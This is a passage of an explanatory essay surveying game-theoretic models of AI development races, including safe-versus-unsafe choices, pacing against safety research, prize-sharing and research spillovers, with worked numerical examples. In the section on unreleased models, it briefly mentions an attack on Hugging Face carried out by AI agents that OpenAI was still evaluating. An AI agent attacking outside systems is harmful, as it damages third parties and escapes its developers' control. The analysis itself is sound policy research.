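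Han and colleagues average all payoffs per round. Two safe developers each get half the prize, or *B*/(2*W*) per round, plus half the market minus the cost of safety. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets more than half the market and the whole prize, which comes to *sB*/*W* per round because it wins in fewer rounds. The model multiplies the unsafe developer's total payoff by 1 − *p*, the chance of avoiding a disaster. The safe developer gets none of the prize.

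The outcome depends on how *B*/*W*, the prize spread over the length of the race, compares with *b*. In the *early regime*, *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*, and ordinary sales have little effect on the outcome. In the *late regime*, it is much smaller, and the prize has little effect.

In the early regime, two unsafe developers collect the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off being unsafe if *s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe development is 50% faster, this threshold is 0.33.

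The second threshold determines which behaviour spreads, and comes from the same risk-dominance test that predicted students' choices. Safe development passes this test only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, all developers would gain if everyone were safe, but they drift towards unsafe development.

Conditional strategies don't shift these thresholds. A conditionally safe developer responds after one round, but by then its rival is half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival stays ahead and takes the whole prize. Retaliation costs the rival very little, because a short race leaves few ordinary profits to lose.

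### The same race at different lengths

The payoff formula also shows how the length of the race affects a single pair of developers. The table below gives one developer's average payoff per round. This calculation is not in the paper but uses values from it: *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000, a disaster risk of 0.6 and a 10% chance of detection per round.

| Rounds to finish | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
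|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.0 | 0.84 | 60.9 | 30.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

With 100 rounds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and with 10,000 it is a stag hunt. With 1,000,000 rounds, a developer does better by being safe, whatever its rival does.

The prisoner's dilemma ends at about 7,350 rounds, and the stag hunt ends at 62,500. The risk-dominance test between always safe and always unsafe starts to favour safety at about 21,700 rounds, where *B*/*W* is 0.46. Extra time here makes retaliation effective, and enough of it also gives a developer reason to be safe even if its rival never responds.

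Total sales may have to be very large relative to the final prize before the developers' incentives change. Over the race, the market's total sales are about 2.9 times the prize at 7,350 rounds and 8.7 times at 21,700 rounds. If AI products sold for $1 trillion a year and the prize were worth $10 trillion, with the other values in proportion, developers would face a prisoner's dilemma in any race shorter than about 29 years, and the switch would come at 87 years. Lengthening the timeline from two years to ten would leave them in the prisoner's dilemma.

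Those dates depend heavily on averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize won in two-thirds of the time worth 1.5 times as much. A developer that runs this race only once might care about its total gain instead. Using total gain with the same values, the switch comes at about 2,200 rounds, or roughly nine years in the trillion-dollar example, and even a very short race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Longer races favour safety under both methods, but the length needed differs by a factor of ten.

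### Long races that are too cautious

Han and colleagues also find that developers in some late races are too safe. In a very long race with the same market, a 20% disaster risk and a 50% chance of detection, two unsafe developers would average 1.2 per round each, and two safe ones only 1. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival can get 1.8, because it takes the whole market whenever the rival is caught. Being safe is also the better choice against a safe rival, so both developers end up with 1. In such cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

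That advice counts only the developers' gains and losses, because "social welfare" in the paper means their average payoff. In the main version a disaster hurts only the unsafe developer, and in an extension it also hurts the rival. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster could kill members of the public, a policy that raised developers' earnings by 20% in exchange for a 20% disaster risk would look much worse.

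The strategies themselves contribute to the apparent excess of caution. A conditionally safe developer that copies an unsafe rival behaves unsafely in almost every round, but the payoff formula does not count its risk of disaster, which makes conditional safety look more profitable than it should. When the model is changed so that a disaster falls fully on both developers, conditional safety no longer spreads in races where unsafe development would earn them more.

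### Imitators and strategists

The developers in this model copy successful strategies rather than work out their best replies. The main simulations contain 100 developers, and each occasionally compares its earnings with another's. The more the other developer earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. This reasonably describes a large industry that learns by trial and error. It suits a handful of AI developers less well, because they can anticipate one another's moves and can't watch many earlier races to see which strategy won.

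A strategic developer choosing between always safe and always unsafe would be unsafe below about 7,350 rounds and safe above 62,500, the two boundaries calculated above. Imitation predicts the same outcomes in those ranges. Between the boundaries, imitators tend towards unsafe below 21,700 rounds and safe above it, while strategic developers could settle on either. A rival's promise, an inspection or a record of good conduct could decide which they choose, but a model of imitation includes none of these.

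### Whether more time brings more rivals

Adding developers makes the early regime more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, Han and colleagues' dilemma zone covers disaster risks from 0.33 to 0.94. The chance that at least one team is unsafe rises with the number of teams, and a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

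When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda adds that firms can do better if one of them can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, because the others should respond by slowing down too.

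If longer timelines bring in more competitors, the added competition could undo some of the benefit of having more time. New competitors are plausible because techniques spread, and Forethought's scenarios for 2035 allow for companies and government projects that are not among today's leaders. But training the most capable AI systems could also become so expensive that weaker developers merge or give up. None of these race models settles the question, because they take the number of firms as given when they examine the length of the race.

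New entrants could make a long race less safe, because they divide the ordinary profits that make safety worthwhile. With a market worth 6 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a 10% chance of detection, two developers are jointly better off being safe if the disaster risk is above 26%. For five developers sharing the same market, the threshold is 81%. If the market grows in step with the number of developers, however, entry changes little. With the values from the earlier example, the many-team version of the model, which treats detection slightly differently, puts the switch at about 15,600 rounds for two developers and 17,100 for five. Safety therefore depends on whether the extra years add customers as fast as they add competitors.

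Who competes with whom may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which unsafe development was much less common when a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Spreading players evenly over a grid made almost no difference. The leading AI developers all compete directly with one another, so they resemble the fully connected group in which Han and colleagues found the dilemma.

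### How much a small lead matters

Both of the first two models let the front-runner win for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. They keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' set-up, with two states as the competitors, but give the side that is behind some chance of winning. If the rivals' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

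exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A side that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and 99% when *m* is 50. The earlier model is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information about rivals' capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so making capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each side to guess at the other's. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races in which the slightest lead decides the winner.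 Developers that test each other's models would want to know how decisive their race is.

A race that ends later may also be less decisive, though not necessarily. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, and less so when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If very powerful AI arrives within two years, it will probably come from extending today's methods, and the developer with the most computing power will have a strong advantage. If it takes twenty, those methods were probably missing something, and a developer that is behind today might find it. Longer timelines would then also reduce what developers gain by cutting corners, though this reasoning is a conjecture, not a result of the model.

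### Splitting the prize

Rivals could also make winning less important by sharing what the winner gets. Armstrong and colleagues use *e* to measure the gap between winning and losing, and suggest narrowing it through shared technology, joint projects or common aims. In their two-team example with no information about capabilities, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from half its maximum to the maximum, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero. If the prize is a fixed sum of money, giving the loser one-third of it makes *e* 0.5.

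The same idea works in Han and colleagues' race. Return to the 100-round case, where being unsafe was the better choice whatever the rival did, and suppose that the winner must hand part of the final prize to the loser unless a disaster destroys it. These results follow from the payoff formula but are not in the paper:

| Loser's share of the prize | Effect on a 100-round race |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | Prisoner's dilemma: being unsafe always pays more |
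| 16% to 33% | Stag hunt, with unsafe development the safer bet |
| 33% to 50% | Stag hunt, with safe development the safer bet |
| 50% | Being safe always pays more |

Giving the loser a third of the prize improves safety as much as making the race more than 200 times longer. Developers can't choose when very powerful AI becomes possible, but they could in principle decide in advance how to divide the gains. Even a fairly small share for the loser makes trust useful.

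A promise to share the prize is hard to enforce. After the race, the winner has the least reason to keep its word and, in the extreme case, more power than anyone who might try to make it do so. Threats of future retaliation don't help, since there may be no later round. The arrangement would have to take effect before anyone won, for example by having developers hold shares in each other, but this would create problems under competition law. Some prizes, such as control over how the technology develops, are also hard to divide.

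Real races may already be less winner-take-all than the models assume. Scientists who come second to a discovery usually keep some of the credit, and several AI developers could keep selling powerful systems at the same time. If developers overestimate the winner's share, they will be more reckless than their situation warrants.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think that slowing down is too risky for anyone often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out when that description is correct. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration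 by either country does the same expected harm to both, because it makes AGI more dangerous.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost.

Otherwise it is a coordination game much like the stag hunt. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.25 × 80, or 20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 15 and a coordination game if it is 25.

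So the disagreement is largely about numbers. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who favour racing underestimate the risks and overestimate the private benefits of winning. In RAND's inequality, either mistake would make a coordination game look like a prisoner's dilemma.

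But the prospect of great harm to both sides does not always deter them from racing. Tan models the race between the United States and China in *The Suicide Region* and finds that a catastrophe that would strike both sides does not affect either side's decision, while the advantage of winning still does. Dziuda reasons the same way about firms. In RAND's model, this reasoning applies only once one country has accelerated, because the damage then occurs whatever the other does. If one country is holding back, the other can still prevent the damage by holding back too.

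That condition is harder to meet with several rivals. If a developer holds back and has one rival that is 80% likely to do the same, the chance that everyone holds back is 80%. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance is 41%. Every developer could prefer joint restraint and still have good reason to expect that at least one rival won't hold back.

RAND's report also adds time to the model. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does both countries earn interim returns, which play the part of ordinary profits. A longer expected wait gives these returns more weight, but this can work in either direction. The following cases use the numbers above and assume that each country chooses its pace once and keeps to it:

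- With a shared cost of 15, the final prize tempts countries to accelerate. If restraint earns 1 more per round than breaking away, it becomes stable once the expected wait is more than six rounds.
- With a shared cost of 25, fear of catastrophe is enough to hold countries back at the end. If restraint earns 1 *less* per round than breaking away, it is stable only while the expected wait is under six rounds.

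In the second case, a longer timeline destroys cooperation. The catastrophe happens only once, while the revenue lost through restraint mounts up every year.

For companies, the effect of a longer race therefore depends on whether careful developers earn more than careless ones before the race is decided. Customers who avoid unreliable products, courts that award damages and regulators that block unsafe releases all favor careful developers. In Han and colleagues' long races, the disaster that wipes out an unsafe developer's earnings represents these pressures. Without them, an unsafe developer would earn more in every ordinary round and have the better chance at the prize, so extra rounds would give it no reason to change.

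### How people play the race

The models show what developers would do if they followed certain rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a version of the race for money. They matched participants in pairs, with each person playing a company. The main regressions cover 338 people.

Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and a safe one earned 1. Against an unsafe opponent, they earned 2 and 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100, or tied players split it. But winners and tied players could lose everything they had earned, and this risk rose with their proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on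 the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no less likely to make unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The prize rule may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead at the finish. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, and otherwise the player wins the whole prize instead of half. The player's expected earnings therefore rise from 59 to about 99. A high maximum risk discourages constant unsafe choices but leaves a strong incentive to make one at the right moment.

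The clearest pattern in the data was that players copied their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. This resembles the tit-for-tat behaviour of students in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a race, one careless developer can therefore set off a series of defensive responses.

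The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice in one of the two fullest analyses, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in the other. The association disappeared or slightly reversed for players whose own last move had been unsafe. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

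In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and extended it to groups of up to five. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less safe. Some models could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence about competitors who understand what they are doing.

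Neither study tests whether a longer race is safer. In the human experiment, every pair played at least five rounds, and the race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine rounds. A player who was always safe would earn at most about 9 from those rounds, compared with a prize of 100. All participants were therefore in the early regime, where Han and colleagues expect ordinary profits to matter least. Cutting the chance of ending to 2% would raise the average to 54 rounds, and also cutting the prize to 10 would make ordinary earnings several times larger than the prize. Varying the two separately would show whether people respond to the length of the race, the size of the prize or the balance between them.

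## When safety research can catch up

In most of the races described so far, waiting does not make the next system safer. But if safety research keeps making progress, slowing down gives it time to catch up with capabilities.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking developers would slow down for this reason without a government making them. In their model, the answer depends on how fast capabilities can advance compared with safety research. The model does not include a date for the arrival of very powerful AI.

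### Two developers and a rising threshold

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A developer's *capability* is the total progress it has made, and the *capability frontier* is the higher of the two developers' capabilities. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that current safety research can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do.

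The frontier poses no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Above it, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk may be constant or grow with the frontier's distance above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because an existing system stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

Until a disaster happens, a developer with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *A*′, earns profits at the rate

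exp(α*A* − β*A*′).

A developer's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both developers earn more if they advance together. There is no final prize, so a lead is worth only the extra profits it brings.

### Racing, pacing or either

In the main result, each developer's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold. Pacing then means that developers level with each other and with the threshold both advance at speed *g*. A developer that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the possible equilibria are:

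| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both developers pace with the case where both race. If both pace, profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no danger. If both race, profits grow at rate α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected value at rate λ. Racing is better for both when α − β − λ > *g*(α − β), or equivalently when λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β). In that case, the threat of a permanent race, as in grim trigger, cannot sustain permanent pacing, because the developers would prefer the race.

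The upper cutoff comes from the case in which the leader's rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits at the same rate whether the leader races or paces, so it doesn't affect the leader's choice. Racing adds α − λ to the leader's growth rate and pacing adds *g*α, so the leader prefers to race when λ is below (1 − *g*)α. Above that cutoff, the leader prefers to pace even if the rival never slows down.

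### Slowing the fastest possible race

If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. A hazard of 0.3 is below both, so racing is the only equilibrium. If one unit of time is ten years, the hazard is 3% a year. Profits grow by about 10% a year when both developers race and 5% when both pace. Subtracting the hazard leaves racing at 7%, still above the 5% from pacing. When both race, the chance of a disaster passes one half after about 23 years.

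Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1. The extension to a general top speed, *s*, is not in their paper, but it follows from the same comparisons. When both developers race, their growth rate after subtracting the hazard is *s*(α − β) − λ, and pacing still gives *g*(α − β). A leader facing a permanent racer compares *s*α − λ with *g*α. The cutoffs therefore become

(*s* − *g*)(α − β) and (*s* − *g*)α.

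Lowering the top speed in the example changes the outcome:

| Top speed | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

At a top speed of 0.6, racing together yields 3% a year after subtracting the hazard, while pacing together still yields 5%. If a limit on computing power held both developers to 0.6, they could still exceed the safe speed of 0.5, but they would no longer want to. One developer slowing down alone would not have this effect, because its rival could still go at full speed.

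In this model, a longer timeline therefore helps if AI arrives later because capabilities advance more slowly, but not if capabilities leap suddenly at the end, which would raise *s* just when safety research most needed to keep up. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 would give the same cutoffs as lowering the top speed from 1 to 0.6, since only the difference between the two speeds matters.

Speeding up capability and safety research by the same factor makes racing more attractive. Suppose the top speed is 0.6, and AI then doubles the pace of capability research to 1.2 and safety research to 1.0. If the hazard stays at 0.3, the cutoffs double to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing becomes an equilibrium again. To keep the gap between the two speeds at 0.1, AI would have to speed up safety research more than capability research.

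### When patience matters

The discount rate does not appear in either cutoff because, with a constant hazard, racing brings both its extra growth and its full danger from the start. Patient and impatient developers therefore compare the same two rates and reach the same decision.

This changes if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. The extra profits then begin immediately, while most of the danger comes later, after the frontier has moved well ahead of safety research. An impatient developer gives that later danger little weight. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does. A lower discount rate raises the effective hazard and can move the developers from racing to pacing.

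One of their illustrations uses the same α, β and *g* as the example above, with a hazard that starts at zero. If the model's unit of time is ten years, each year of racing adds about 3.2 percentage points to the annual hazard. At a discount rate of 30% a year, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Applying their formula to other discount rates shows that pacing is the only equilibrium below about 25% a year and racing is the only one above about 65%.

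As in the earlier calculations for repeated dealings, the discount rate can include the chance that the race will end. With 10% interest, the two boundaries correspond to expecting about 6.6 and 1.8 more years of dealings. In this example, developers who expect less than 1.8 years always race, and those who expect more than 6.6 always pace from the threshold. This assumes that profits stop when the race ends. A prize for whoever was ahead when it ended would make racing more attractive.

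Patience also matters if safety research has already fallen behind. Tied developers above the threshold have to give up growth, and remain in danger, until it catches up. If that would take too long, they race, even where pacing is an equilibrium. With a top speed of 0.7 and a constant hazard of 0.3, the formulas give a longest acceptable wait of about three months for a two-year horizon, six months for a five-year horizon and 15 months for a 20-year horizon. Developers may therefore reject or break an agreement to slow down that they would have kept if it had come earlier.

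### Trust in the middle region

Between the cutoffs, both developers would rather pace together than race together, but each should race if it is sure that the other always will. This is a stag hunt, as before, except that safety research now progresses during the game.

In the 0.9 example, suppose a developer on the threshold has a small lead of 0.1. Measured against its current profits, racing is worth 0.3448. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival paces once level, the formula gives 0.3699. The leader should pace if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader loses only about 1.5%, because it can start racing again.

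Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar division in a simpler game between two countries that each choose once whether to race or pause. In the "Preemption" world, racing is the only stable outcome. In the "Trust" world, both countries prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to pause. In the "Subversion" world, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A developer that waits for its rival therefore has to know whether the rival intends to stop once it catches up.

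Watching a rival developer more closely does not always settle doubts about whether it will stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two developers in which safety research makes no progress, stopping is permanent, and each developer suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever.

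At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can initially make cooperation harder. If a developer will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and the equilibrium in which both stop at once may disappear. That equilibrium returns when detection becomes fast enough. Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing to stop on the same date and checking that both had done so.

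### Models that rivals cannot see

To study models that developers use only internally, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger. A developer that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. The rival can race too once it finds out, but it can't close the gap.

The effect of the lag depends on the hazard:

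- **Below the lower cutoff,** no lag is short enough to sustain joint pacing.
- **Between the cutoffs,** joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. This result also requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff however far the frontier moves ahead.
- **At or above the upper cutoff,** joint pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

At the maximum lag, secretly racing and then facing a permanent race is worth as much as continuing to pace. In the example with a top speed of 0.7 and a hazard of 0.3, the maximum is about 33 months if the developers expect to deal with each other for five more years, and about 15 months if they expect two. Patience therefore affects how long racing can stay secret before it becomes worth more than pacing, even though it does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant.

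Those limits are generous because the hazard is halfway between the cutoffs. If the top speed is 0.79, the lower cutoff rises to 0.29, just under the hazard, and the five-year limit falls to less than two months. Ordinary internal use alone could then prevent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an independent evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

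Revealing more may still backfire in the highly decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. The lag model also treats unreleased systems as harmless, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still evaluating. Because systems can be dangerous before release, outside evaluators have another reason to examine them early, and a developer that races in secret faces more risk itself.

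### Who produces the safety progress?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises by itself. Neither developer funds safety research, chooses how much to do or decides whether to share the results, so the model explains when rivals would slow down together but not when they would cooperate on the research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain that connects the two, in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

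The speed *g* is also unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative scenario, which takes its main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a month of research at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. A developer in this scenario has to halve the danger of its final system almost six times to meet a chosen limit on the monthly hazard. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety research, so meeting the limit takes about 17 months.

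The scenario allows 30 months in total, with 18 months of development at full speed and a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the danger limit and the deadline. A real plan would need productivity above 57%, since the developer also has to build the system. Putting all the developer's computing power into safety multiplies the safety share by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

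Gan also distinguishes *state hazard* from *step hazard*. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability and accumulates for as long as the system exists. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Without any safety progress, slowing down adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Slowing down makes development safer only if the extra safety research reduces later danger by more than the added state hazard.

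*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes only state hazard and two developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both hazards, several developers and a commercial prize for getting ahead. The model covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses top human experts. Gan sets the numbers so that three racing developers take 18 months to get through this period and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

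The difference comes from how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, a developer accepts another month if it lowers the total accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds and could lose the prize by waiting. The period lasts 27.7 months with two developers and 14.6 months with four or five, and the risk rises from 53% to 81%.

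The two models differ on whether faster safety progress slows the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it favours pacing, because a developer can stay completely safe while moving faster. In Gan's, better safety research makes any given speed less dangerous, so developers give up some of that added safety to go faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%, but developers then raise the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%.

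In Gan's model, developers choose one share for the whole period and cannot respond to each other, which rules out the reciprocal pacing that the other model allows. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that progress in safety research will lead rivals to slow down. A slowdown is most plausible when developers can pace themselves against a recognised standard for when a system is safe enough.

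### When a rival might finish first

A race with a finish line gives developers another reason not to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries developing a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. Each country has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance to the next level in each period. It can deploy the technology immediately or wait until it knows more. At the highest level, deployment is safe and certain to succeed. Below that level, a country can deploy either a powerful version or a weaker but safer one.

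A disaster costs each country 1 and losing costs *e*, again a measure of enmity between 0 and 1. Suppose both are at the middle level. If they wait, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected loss is *e*/2. Deploying the weaker version has some chance, *q*, of ending the race immediately, and part of that is the chance of causing a disaster, *d*. Deploying is better when

*qe* > 2*d*.

If the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the countries wait only if *e* is at most 0.04, meaning that a disaster is at least 25 times as bad as losing. This threshold does not depend on how fast they learn, because waiting does no harm in itself and each side expects a 50% chance that the other will reach mastery first, however long it takes. More time to learn safety therefore does not remove the temptation to act early.

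Better safety research can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, with *e* at 0.3, a leader and a laggard both deploy the most powerful version they can if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, both hold back at first. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. Gan's developers respond similarly to safer technology, although they adjust their speed rather than when they deploy.

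According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with little hope of winning, or only moderate enmity towards the leader, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to win may use it while still behind. Letting such a rival catch up can reduce the danger, as it does in the pacing equilibrium.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives safety learning a more explicit role. In the paper's "suicide region" model, the chance that a system is safe after τ years of research is 1 − exp(−*kτ*), where *k* is the learning rate. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer the same loss, *D*. When the winner takes everything, deploying first beats letting the rival deploy once the system's value exceeds its cost divided by the chance that it is safe. The size of *D* doesn't affect this comparison because both sides suffer the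 loss whoever deploys.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost is 1, *D* is 100 and *k* is 0.2. After one year of research, a developer will try to deploy first if the system is worth more than 5.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 457. The suicide region lies between these two values, which fall to 1.6 and 60 after five years, and to 1.2 and 17 after ten. More research shrinks the region, but also lowers the value at which a developer will rush to deploy.

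Tan adds that developers' confidence in their own safety work can make the rush worse. A developer that believes its system is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's sees an extra gain of 5 from deploying first, which grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan does not expect voluntary pauses to work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

This conclusion depends on what the rival would do during the pause. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy at the same level of safety. If the rival would also wait, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. In the example, a sixth year of research raises the chance of a safe system from 63% to 70% and lowers each side's expected loss by 6.7. For a system worth 2, deploying first instead of second in year five gains only about 0.26. An extra year is valuable if both developers take it,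 but a developer that takes it alone may only leave its rival to decide whether to deploy.

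## What rivals gain and lose by sharing safety research

The pacing models leave out the decision to share research, which, unlike a decision to slow down, can't be reversed. Economists have studied research sharing between rivals since the 1980s, mostly for firms whose research lowers production costs. Much of what they found applies to AI developers, with adjustments for the danger that a rival's system might cause a disaster.

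### Research that leaks to rivals

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the standard model. Two firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by one dollar per item and its rival's by β dollars. β is the *spillover*, the share of one firm's research that benefits its rival without payment.

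Doing *x* units of research costs γ*x*²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. Let *M* be the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' original production cost, and let *b* measure how quickly the price falls as output rises. If each firm chooses its research alone, it does

*M*(2 − β) / (4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If the firms choose their research to maximise their combined profits, but still compete for customers, each does

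*M*(1 + β) / (4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²).

The two amounts are equal when β is one half. Above that, joint decisions lead to more research, and below it they lead to less.

The threshold comes from the competition for customers. In this model, a firm's own production cost affects its output twice as much as its rival's cost does. When the rival does one more unit of research, the firm's cost falls by β, which helps the firm by 2β, and the rival's cost falls by 1, which hurts the firm by 1. The net effect, 2β − 1, is positive only if β is above one half. Firms take this effect on each other into account only if they decide together how much research to do.

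With *M* = 100, *b* = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give:

| Spillover, β | Research per firm, decided separately | Research per firm, decided jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general, early-stage research spills over more than the development of a specific product because it is hard to keep private. By this reasoning, a new way of testing whether a model is deceptive would have a high β, and the engineering that makes the test run cheaply on one company's models would have a low one.

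### Pooling the results

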